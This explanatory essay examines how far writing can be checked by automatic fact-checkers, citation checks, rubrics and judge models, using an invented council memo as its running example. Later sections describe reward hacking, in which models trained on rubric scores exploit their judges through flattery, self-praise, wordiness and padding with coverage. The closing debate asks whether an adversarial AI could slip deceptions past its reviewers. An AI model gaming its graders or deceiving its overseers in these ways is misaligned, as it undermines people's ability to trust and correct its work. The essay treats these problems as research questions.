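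Finally, good writers leave things out on purpose. Fox and colleagues tried flagging notes that lacked any fact graded "supporting" or higher, rather than only notes that lacked a critical fact. This caught 59% of notes with an omission but also 36% of the intact notes, because sound notes often leave such facts out. For a councillor with 12 minutes to read an essay, the three considerations that should decide the vote are more useful than thirty that might be relevant. In fiction, the omission may be the point, as in Ernest Hemingway's story "Hills Like White Elephants," where a couple discusses an abortion without ever saying the word. The story would score lower on a rubric that rewarded coverage.

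## Which parts of a text can be turned into checks?

Checks can test much of what a text contains, though they cannot show that nothing important is missing. The paragraph below, from an invented memo by a council officer, includes a statistic, a causal claim, a citation, a calculation and a recommendation. The report by Marsh that it cites is also invented.

> Last year 9 of the High Street's 60 shops stood empty. Traffic is driving shoppers away. Marsh (2024) studied ten similar towns that closed their main streets to cars, found that trade rose in eight, and called the results "encouraging". Closing ours would cost £120,000 and raise the council's rents by £40,000 a year, so the scheme would pay for itself in three years. The council should close the street to cars.

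### Four groups of properties

| How to settle it | Examples from the memo |
|---|---|
| Code computes it exactly | The paragraph has 72 words. £120,000 divided by £40,000 is 3. The word "encouraging" appears in Marsh's report. |
| Somebody compares it with a source | The council's property register lists 9 empty shops out of 60. Marsh's figures show that trade rose in eight towns. |
| A judge applies a narrow criterion | The paragraph gives evidence that traffic keeps shoppers away. The recommendation names who should act and what they should do. |
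| A judge considers the whole | Empty shops are the problem that matters most. The ten towns deserve this much emphasis. |

Exact checks are easy to run, but they cover less than they seem to. Code can confirm that the word "encouraging" appears in Marsh's report, even if the full sentence is "The results are encouraging but cover only one summer." It can also confirm that the division is correct, but not that it was the right calculation. If the closed street costs £10,000 a year to maintain, the council gains only £30,000 a year and needs four years to recover its money.

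The causal claim belongs in more than one group. A judge can quickly see that the memo gives no evidence for it, but finding out whether it is true would take a study, because a new retail park may have drawn the shoppers away instead. No source could confirm the recommendation, so a judge has to weigh everything else in the memo and what it leaves out.

### Looking up one claim at a time

Automatic fact-checkers work mainly on the second group. Designs differ, but a typical one would handle the memo like this:

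1. A language model splits the text into claims that each state one thing. The memo yields about nine, such as "The High Street has 60 shops" and "Trade rose in eight of the ten towns".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Closing ours" becomes "Closing the High Street to cars", with the name of the town.
3. It drops anything that nobody could look up, in this case the recommendation.
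4. A program searches for each remaining claim and collects the passages it finds.
5. A language model decides whether those passages support the claim.
6. The program reports the share of claims with support.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of this method to short biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the only source. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model, and paying people to check one biography cost $4. An automatic version estimated each model's score with an error of less than 2%, but that score is an average over many biographies, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out. The method also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source never contradicts itself, and that every fact matters equally. The researchers chose biographies because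 they roughly fit these assumptions, but a policy memo may violate all three.

SAFE (2024) searched the web instead of Wikipedia, which let it check claims on other subjects but required many calls to language models and search engines. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that it can need 13 calls for a single claim. Two calls make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five write search queries, five run them, and one produces the verdict. The nine claims in the memo could therefore take 117 calls.

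Later systems search more selectively. FIRE (2025) stops searching once it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore (2025) uses a model trained to extract and judge claims together. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. Zheng and colleagues compared these systems on texts in which people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported.

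| Checker | Average searches per text | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 66% |
| FIRE (2025) | 37.7 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without searching | 0 | 42% |

Searching now takes far fewer resources, but even the best of these checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. On a second set of texts, EAVer accepted 42% of unsupported claims and VeriFastScore accepted 38%. Stronger models might do better, since EAVer ran on a small model and the older systems ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

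Some of the errors involve claims that look familiar. EAVer was right about 85% of the claims for which its confidence was high and 80% of those for which it was lowest, but only 67% of those in between. One example is "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search finds pages that mention both years, and the verdict depends on what "won" means.

Splitting the text seems to cause fewer problems, at least for factual prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a hand check of 410 extracted claims found one that misstated the original text, and three claims that the model had failed to extract. But *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the way a model splits a text also affects the score. If one of the memo's nine claims is false, the memo scores 8 out of 9, or 89%. Splitting the true claim about Marsh's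 ten towns into three smaller ones raises the score to 10 out of 11, or 91%, though the memo has not changed.

Much information is also missing from the web. A search would probably not find the council's property register, so a check could label the claim about empty shops unsupported even if it is true.

### Whether citations support their claims

A citation should make a claim easier to check by showing where to look. Code can often confirm that the cited work exists. *BizSage* (2026), a paper about an AI system for business research, checked both whether cited works existed and whether they were on the right topic. The system invented none of its 894 citations. A rival system, InternAgent-1.5, invented five, and about 40% of its real citations came from unrelated fields. The BizSage researchers were testing their own system, and they did not check whether the cited works supported the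 claims.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested whether citations support the claims they accompany, using 4,649 real citations that three language models gave when answering biomedical research questions. A judge model read the title and abstract of each cited paper and rated 37.4% of the citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. With a second judge model, the last figure was 10.6%. Both models may have underrated papers that give the relevant result only in the full text.

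Nearly half of these citations give only partial support, so the success rate depends on how one counts them. It is 37% if partial support counts as a failure, 61% if it counts as half a success, and 84% if it counts as a full success.

Partial support can be hard to identify. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge model to treat support as partial when a source supports only one component of a claim. Suppose Marsh counted visitors, not sales, and found more visitors in eight towns. That supports part of the memo's sentence, but someone has to decide whether more visitors means that "trade rose". In longer reports, a checker may first have to work out which citation goes with which sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells annotators to look in earlier paragraphs and in the list of sources at the end.

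A report can also cite accurately but too seldom, so *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures both accuracy and thoroughness. In its worked example, four of a report's seven citations are accurate, which gives an accuracy of 57%. The report could have made ten accurate citations to its listed sources, so its thoroughness is 40%.

### The cost of checking by hand

Suppose the full memo contains 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up. Checking them all takes three hours and twenty minutes.

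The five minutes is an assumption, and the real time varies widely. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 bought 10 to 16 minutes of work on a biography, well under a minute per fact. The facts were simple, and the answers were usually on one known Wikipedia page. Rasheed and Banerjee argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that the main effort in checking an AI research report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, not reading the report.

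If checking a memo takes 200 minutes, the tenfold ratio in Brandolini's law holds when somebody wrote the memo in 20. An officer who spent two working days researching and writing it would have worked nearly five times as long as the checker. An AI model might draft it in one minute, so checking would take 200 times as long as writing. The law is therefore most accurate for writers who skip the research, and AI has made text quick to produce whether or not anybody did the research.

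Spot checks save time but can miss false claims. Looking up ten of the 40 claims at random takes 50 minutes. If four of the 40 are false, this has about a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 25%, and the whole recommendation may depend on that claim. A checker would do better to start with the claims that matter most, but choosing them requires judgement.

### Turning judgement into yes-or-no questions

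When no source can settle whether a text has a property, a rubric can replace that broad question with many narrow ones. The best-known example is HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for them. Some criteria describe things a reply should do, and others describe faults. A judge model, originally GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

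Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. It scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to criteria that replies met and criteria they did not. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. A newer grader did better on a Chinese medical test, *ClinConsensus* (2026), scoring 0.844 and 0.808 against two groups of physicians.

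Physicians still disagreed when the questions were narrow. They split on 22.5% of the cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting a few bad criteria would help little. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked relevant context, and they split mostly over borderline replies. Many of the questions were also less factual than their yes-or-no form suggests. A majority vote of three language models classed about 70% of the criteria as requiring a value judgement.

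Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, automated the writing of rubrics as well, so that the scores could serve as rewards in training. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 yes-or-no items. It labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model decides which items a reply meets, and a program computes

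score = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items).

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours of treatment. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric checks whether the reply uses the formula, recommends about 150 units and explains why it does not recommend the full amount. A judge with little medical knowledge could check these points, because the rubric contains the answer. In the researchers' tests, judge models of every size were better at preferring a physician-approved reply to a deliberately worsened version when they had rubrics, and small models improved most. But such a rubric repeats any mistake in its reference answer, and nobody has a reference answer for the council's memo.

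A rubric also misses errors that its author did not expect. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took replies to HealthBench questions and had a language model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed a sample and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The most common result was an unchanged score. With ties counted as half, the rubric ranked the original above the flawed version 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, a reply with a dose a hundred times too high got a score indistinguishable from the safe original's.

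The rubrics worked best when they named the fact the error had changed. Rubric writers could do this for errors they could foresee, such as failing to send a seriously ill patient to a doctor. It was much harder for doses and numerical thresholds, because a reply can get many different numbers wrong.

Looking up claims caught many of these errors. The researchers applied a simplified version of SAFE to 380 pairs of replies with equal rubric scores. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, and the true rate of false alarms is unknown. A person would still have to sort through the flagged claims.

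### Why item scores do not add up to quality

Even if a judge answers every item correctly, someone still has to choose how much each item counts. The table shows scores for the council's memo and an invented rival, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

| Item | Weight | Council's memo | Rival memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific action | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
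| Gives evidence that traffic deters shoppers | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| States the cost | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a source for other towns' results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **0.73** | **0.73** |

With these weights the memos tie. The council's memo wins 0.80 to 0.60 if every item counts equally, but the rival wins 0.82 to 0.65 if the essential items count double. The answers to the five questions are the same each time, and nothing in either memo shows which weights are right.

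Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights by hand and warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". They got their best results overall by showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking it for a single mark out of ten. This avoids choosing numerical weights, but the last step is again an overall judgement.

Adding up points also treats the items as independent. Suppose a rubric gives one point for a realistic estimate of the extra rents and another for working out the payback period correctly. If the officer invented the £40,000, the memo loses the first point but keeps the second, although a payback period calculated from an invented number is worthless. The rubric's author could make the second point conditional on the first, but would have to foresee every such connection.

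*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes this problem of dependent items and several others. For example, a list of criteria encourages judges to ignore everything that is not on it, and rubrics separate poor work from acceptable work better than they separate good work from excellent work. The survey also cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality with which the scores have no correlation. That standard may be one that nobody holds, but the proof does rule out a single list that suits every purpose.

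True claims can also make a bad argument. Suppose all nine claims in the memo are true, but the nine shops stood empty because their landlord was repairing a shared roof. The memo doesn't include the claim that traffic emptied them, but most readers will infer it because the two facts appear side by side. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) calls such combinations "montage lies" and notes that fact-checkers miss them when verifying each claim separately.

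Irrelevant claims add nothing to a text, even when they are true. If the officer added ten correct facts about the town's medieval market, a larger share of the memo's claims would be supported, but the memo would be worse. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that common factuality scores give credit for irrelevant claims. When they filtered out those claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers.

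*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rubrics with overall judgement on legal work. A language model completed 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some of the results with detailed rubrics that other legal experts had written. They also chose the better result from pairs. Rankings from the paired choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. The paired choices also took less than half the time. The two methods differed less on single judgements, where paired choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%.

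This is good evidence against those rubrics, but it may exaggerate the weakness of rubrics in general. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) objects that the three levels differed in every respect at once, which favours judging by overall impression. Real answers often address different legal issues, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had tested these rubrics against graded answers beforehand. On American law exams, a judge model that used a rubric to compare answers in pairs did about as well as one that scored each answer separately.

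## What happens when models are trained to satisfy the checks?

A rubric may be a fair guide to the quality of essays whose writers never saw it, but a model trained on the rubric's scores learns to produce whatever scores highly, including kinds of text that the rubric's author never considered. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

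### Why scores and quality diverge

Suppose a rubric for the essay about the high street gives one point for each relevant consideration. Essays by people might cover between three and ten. Those that cover more are usually better because their writers did more research, so a test on these essays would show that the rubric works. But a model trained on the score could learn to mention thirty considerations. In a 3,000-word essay, that leaves 100 words for each, which is too few to explain most of them, yet the essay gets three times as many points as the highest-scoring human essay. The test correctly showed that the rubric works on essays by people, but it included no essays that covered so many considerations so briefly.

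Random errors in scoring do less harm. Suppose a score is the sum of a draft's quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If a judge picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts, on average half of the winner's lead in score over a typical draft is error. The winner's quality is still about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best draft. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but the chosen draft is still better than a typical one. Training makes texts worse than they were at the start only if something raises the score while lowering the quality, as the extra considerations do.

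Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They needed to know the true quality at every stage, so they let one large model's "gold" scores stand in for human verdicts. They trained smaller reward models to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitated score kept rising, but beyond a certain point, as *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the finding, further optimisation lowered the gold score. When the researchers simply picked the best of several answers, the improvement in the gold score roughly followed the formula

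improvement = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The improvement is greatest when d is α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Larger reward models generally did better. Because a model also supplied the gold scores, the experiment did not measure how human opinion would have changed. Ordinary training has no gold score, so a developer cannot tell from the rising training score when to stop.

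### How models exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately examines two ways a model can exploit a rubric. The model can learn to write things that the judge model wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion. It can also meet every criterion properly while getting worse on qualities the rubric does not mention, such as relevance, concision or factual precision.

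A better judge model helps only by wrongly accepting fewer criteria. In one experiment on medical questions, researchers trained a model with a strong judge, then had a panel of three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. It must have reversed its preference on at least 64% of the questions. Neither set of preferences is ground truth, but they cannot both be right about which answers are better overall.

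*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the typical exploits. It studies them by giving a judge model a known bias and observing how the model in training comes to exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking every 20 training steps by grading answers with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between their grades suggests that the model is learning to please the training judge. To prevent this, the method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair faults in the rubrics before training begins.

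### Judges that prefer models to experts

Training goes wrong from the start if the judge prefers worse writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch* by removing one section from each of a set of computer-science papers, such as the abstract or conclusion, and asking a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges. The judges saw each pair of versions in both orders and preferred the model's version to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

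Rubrics strengthened the preference for the model's sections. The researchers had a model write a rubric for each missing section, based on the rest of the paper. When scored with these rubrics, the model's section beat the expert's every time.

These rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section that included something from every part of the paper scored well, even though it read like a summary of the whole paper. The experts lost points for details they had deliberately left to other sections. The instructions for writing the rubrics were partly at fault, because they asked for the specific content that a strong section "must convey". The perfect record against the experts is therefore evidence about coverage checklists, and a rubric with other criteria might have done better.

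In early trials without a word limit, models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, and the longer sections also tended to score higher. The researchers therefore set a target length and had a program deduct points for missing it. Models then spent much of their reasoning counting words.

Epoch AI found a similar fault when it gave models its staff's regular tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 that contained too much information to communicate effectively, whereas a human designer's version was clean and simple. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, all six models tested fell short of the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

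### Learning rubrics from expert writing

Li and colleagues' remedy is to look for rubrics that rank expert writing above a model's, and then to train the model on those. It has six steps:

1. Take a text by an expert, remove a passage and have the model write a replacement.
2. Give another model a set of instructions for writing rubrics. It writes a rubric for the missing passage, and a judge model scores both versions.
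3. Subtract the model's score from the expert's to find the gap.
4. Show an optimiser, also a language model, the gap and the cases where the expert did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the best instructions.
6. Train the writing model on the resulting rubrics, then start again with the trained model, until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

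The optimiser might learn to spot some harmless habit of the model's. To discourage this, the researchers instruct it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It also has a word limit, so it cannot keep adding criteria. They test each version on papers that the optimiser has not seen.

In the first trial, on 13 papers, the experts' average score on the unseen papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The model's lower score accounted for about three-quarters of the change in the gap between them. The optimiser had apparently learned more about the flaws in the model's sections than about the strengths of the experts'.

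The learned instructions give the most weight, 35% to 40%, to keeping each section to its own purpose. A single minor detail that belongs elsewhere limits the score for that criterion to 5. The instructions also treat omission as a virtue and rank a slightly generic section above a detailed one that strays. These rules correct the fault in the coverage checklists, but a model can follow them to excess by leaving out details readers need.

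### Papers, stories and Wikipedia articles

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, on sections from 561 papers. They trained it on the first set of rubrics, learned a second set against the trained model, and trained it on both sets. They learned a third set and used it only for testing. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge, and the scores are scaled so that the experts always get 10.

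| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round is an example of Goodhart's law. The model's score on the rubrics used for training rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the experts' score, while its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Its score on the third set did not change. The optimiser had designed the second set to expose this version's weaknesses, which explains part of the fall. But the untrained model did not have those weaknesses to the same degree, so training had made the model worse in those respects.

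A second round of training returned the score on the second set to its starting value of 10.4 and raised the score on the third from 8.4 to 9.6. That is good progress for a small model. Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, so the trained model places first among the models at 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. But the two are level on the third set, the only one not used in training.

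The optimiser made the second set of rubrics to rank experts above one particular model. They do, but they also rank Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and even the untrained Qwen above the experts, so a rubric that exposes one model's faults can miss those of other models. The researchers' own test is that a good judge should prefer expert writing, and these rubrics fail it with most of the models.

In the story task, a model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote roughly the next 300. In the Wikipedia task, it wrote a section of an article that the site's editors had rated highly. Each experiment had only one round of training.

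| Writer | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The trained model's lead on stories may not mean much, because it was trained on this kind of rubric and its rivals were not. After one round of training on papers, a similar gain did not carry over to other rubrics. The researchers attribute the poor result on Wikipedia partly to the judge used in training, which could barely distinguish the experts' sections from a model's. A small model may also have learned fewer facts about obscure subjects.

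Blind comparisons by people are better evidence that the training helped. The researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained models wrote for the researchers' own papers, and preferred the trained model's section 16 times to 2. For stories, they preferred the trained model's version 19 times to 1. The untrained model's writing often didn't match the author's style and used similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

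Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to luck. But the judges had designed the method themselves, and they may have recognised the qualities they had trained for. They also compared only two versions of the same small model, so the results do not show that the trained model writes better than Claude or GPT-5.6, or that it writes nearly as well as the experts.

### Checks on surface features

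Training on the story rubrics also changed the model's prose in ways that the rubric scores did not reflect. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The researchers therefore added a program that measures 12 features, including sentence length, paragraphing, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

For each feature, a passage gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human author's passage. Beyond that, the mark falls steadily until the difference reaches four standard deviations. The program averages the 12 marks and multiplies the rubric score by the result.

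| Feature | Human authors | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average mark from the code | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

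The code is exact, takes almost no compute, and brought sentence and paragraph lengths much closer to the human average. But the rubric score was 8.2 whether sentences averaged 27 words or 20, so the judge either didn't detect a difference that most readers would notice or didn't count it in the score.

A passage can have the right number of semicolons and still be dull, so the code cannot replace the rubric. The code also needs a human-written version of the same passage for comparison. Researchers have one when they cut the passage from a published novel, but none exists when a council officer wants a new memo.

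### Does expert authorship stand in for quality?

The method assumes the expert's section is better than the model's, but Li and colleagues report no test in which readers chose between the two. When a judge model rates the model's section higher, they count this as the judge's mistake. They are probably often right, given what they found about miniature papers. But experts write some weak sections, and the method would train a model to rate those higher too.

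The choice of experts was also not fully independent of language models, whose judgement the rubrics were meant to correct. For stories, the researchers learned the rubrics from novels by winners of the Nobel and early Pulitzer prizes, and for Wikipedia they relied on the site's editors. For papers, they had a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate the writing in 400 papers, and learned the rubrics from the 13 it rated highest.

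Li and colleagues offer one test of whether their rubrics measure quality: well-written papers should beat a model by more than badly written ones. Papers with high-quality writing outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, medium-quality papers by 0.95 and low-quality papers by 0.37. This is evidence that the rubrics detect more than whether a person wrote the text. But if the quality ratings also came from Muse Spark 1.1, as their description of the data suggests, the test mainly shows that two automatic measures agree.

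Expert passages also differ from a model's in ways that have little to do with quality. The novels are old enough to be out of copyright, so a rubric that favours them may favour the style of a century ago, and the code directly rewards their punctuation. The novelists also had an advantage because a continuation has to match the voice of what came before, and the original passage nearly always does.

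Some of the learned rules look like customs of a particular field. The instructions for abstracts forbid exact numerical results, apart from broad gains. That may suit the computer-science papers in the sample, but medical journals generally expect an abstract to give the main result in numbers, and doctors would want them. The optimiser could not distinguish a field's customs from qualities that make writing better, because both separate the experts' writing from the model's.

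One alternative is to collect experts' verdicts instead of their writing. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters choose the better continuation in each of more than 4,000 pairs. A judge model trained partly on these choices agreed with human verdicts 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This approach does not assume that well-known authors always write well, and it can compare two texts written by models. But it requires paying experts to read, and a judge that disagrees with human verdicts on almost a third of pairs makes many errors that a model in training can exploit.

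### Writing better than the experts'

Li and colleagues hope their method can eventually produce superhuman writing. But its training signal comes from the gap between the experts and the model. When the optimiser can no longer find a gap, the procedure stops without indicating what better writing would look like.

Scores above 10 do not solve this problem. GPT-5.6 scored 11.5 on the second set of rubrics, which could mean that it writes better than the experts or that the rubrics are faulty. The method always treats such a score as a fault in the rubrics, so the optimiser would next search for rubrics that score the experts above the model, even if the model's conclusion were better than the expert's.

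The method could still make a model very useful. A model that consistently matched the experts' best work would write better than most experts do on an ordinary day. Rubrics might also identify the qualities that separate excellent experts from good ones, and a model could then have more of those qualities than any expert. But nobody would have tested the rubrics on writing like that. The model might write better than the experts, or it might repeat the mistake of the essay with thirty considerations, and its score would rise in either case.

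## Is good writing still easier to recognise than to produce?

Many people who could never write a good essay can still tell a good one from a bad one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it. Reading also takes far less effort than writing. If someone spent two working days on the essay about the high street, they worked about 80 times as long as the 12 minutes it takes to read. Reading therefore meets half the definition of a cheap check. If readers' verdicts were also reliable, the claim that prose has no cheap verification procedure would be mostly wrong.

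### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both research how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far this observation extends. People often support the observation by pointing to NP. Wentworth replied that, by definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The comparison therefore shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

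His counterexample is that writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is easier than checking whether any given program halts. Anyone can write one that does, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano answered that most people's belief comes from everyday experience, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to commit it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thinks the same is true of philosophy papers and futurism, especially if writers must justify their claims convincingly, though he accepts that the evidence there is less objective.

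He also argued that a judge need not decide every case. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a pile measures 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who cannot tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for another. Programs always halt if they have no loops and no functions that call themselves. A judge who accepts only these will reject many others that halt, but will never accept one that runs forever.

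Wentworth objected that this strategy is weak against an adversary who searches for work that will fool the judge. The judge sends back work that seems doubtful, so a successful deception gets through. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful chance of catching a fraud is enough for delegating work.

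They also disagreed about what the evidence shows. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice deceptions that work, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if a reviewer doubts that a program has a security hole, somebody can prove there is one by breaking in, but essays seldom allow such a demonstration.

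Wentworth's halting example shows that checking is not always easier than producing, but it shows nothing about essays in particular. There are also practical exceptions. Chen and colleagues cite a study of software testing in which language models were better at writing statements of what a program should do than at judging which such statements were correct.

Christiano's reply shows that a judge who cannot decide every case can still be useful, as long as the judge's doubts are a good guide to the faults. A councillor who cannot follow the essay's traffic forecast can ask for the figures, but one who has never heard of the villages without buses has no doubt to act on and will accept the essay.

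*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* later extended Wentworth's argument to shopping. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. One reader reported that research into popular products had instead mostly turned up clever features. Another objected that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to this dispute only if designing a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the faults.

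The second objection shows that Christiano and Wentworth are partly defending different claims, which can both be true. Christiano argues mainly that checking takes less work than producing, and Wentworth argues mainly that checking is unreliable.

### A formula for the gap

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the generation-verification gap in a way that researchers can measure:

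gap = V(N) − G.

G is the average quality of a single draft by a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then writes N drafts for the same prompt and selects one as the best. V(N) is the average quality of the selected drafts. The model has a gap if V(N) is greater than G for some N.

For two drafts, Motwani and colleagues show that the gap is μ times ν. Here μ is the average difference in quality between the two drafts, and ν is the judge's probability of preferring the better one, minus one half, with pairs weighted by their difference in quality. Suppose half a model's drafts have a quality of 0.4 and half have 0.6. Two drafts differ half the time, by 0.2, so μ is 0.1. If the model picks the better one 70% of the time when they differ, ν is 0.2 and the gap is 0.02, so picking between two drafts raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.52.

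The gap disappears if the drafts become equally good or the judge can no longer tell which is better. It becomes negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft, which can happen when a model learns during training to exploit the judge's mistakes.

A positive gap is weaker evidence than its name suggests. A judge only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to produce one, and the formula doesn't account for how much work the judging takes. The gap is also measured only on drafts that the model can already write, so it doesn't test whether readers can recognise a good essay that they could never have written.

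The gap also depends on the task. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar quantity on questions with known answers. On trivia it was below one percentage point, because a model that cannot produce the correct answer usually cannot recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. One of them solved 9% of the puzzles in single attempts and 26% after filtering its own answers. Smaller models gained almost nothing, although a short program could check such a grid instantly. In experiments with different writers and the same judge, the gap shrank as the writer improved, because a better writer's errors are harder to detect.

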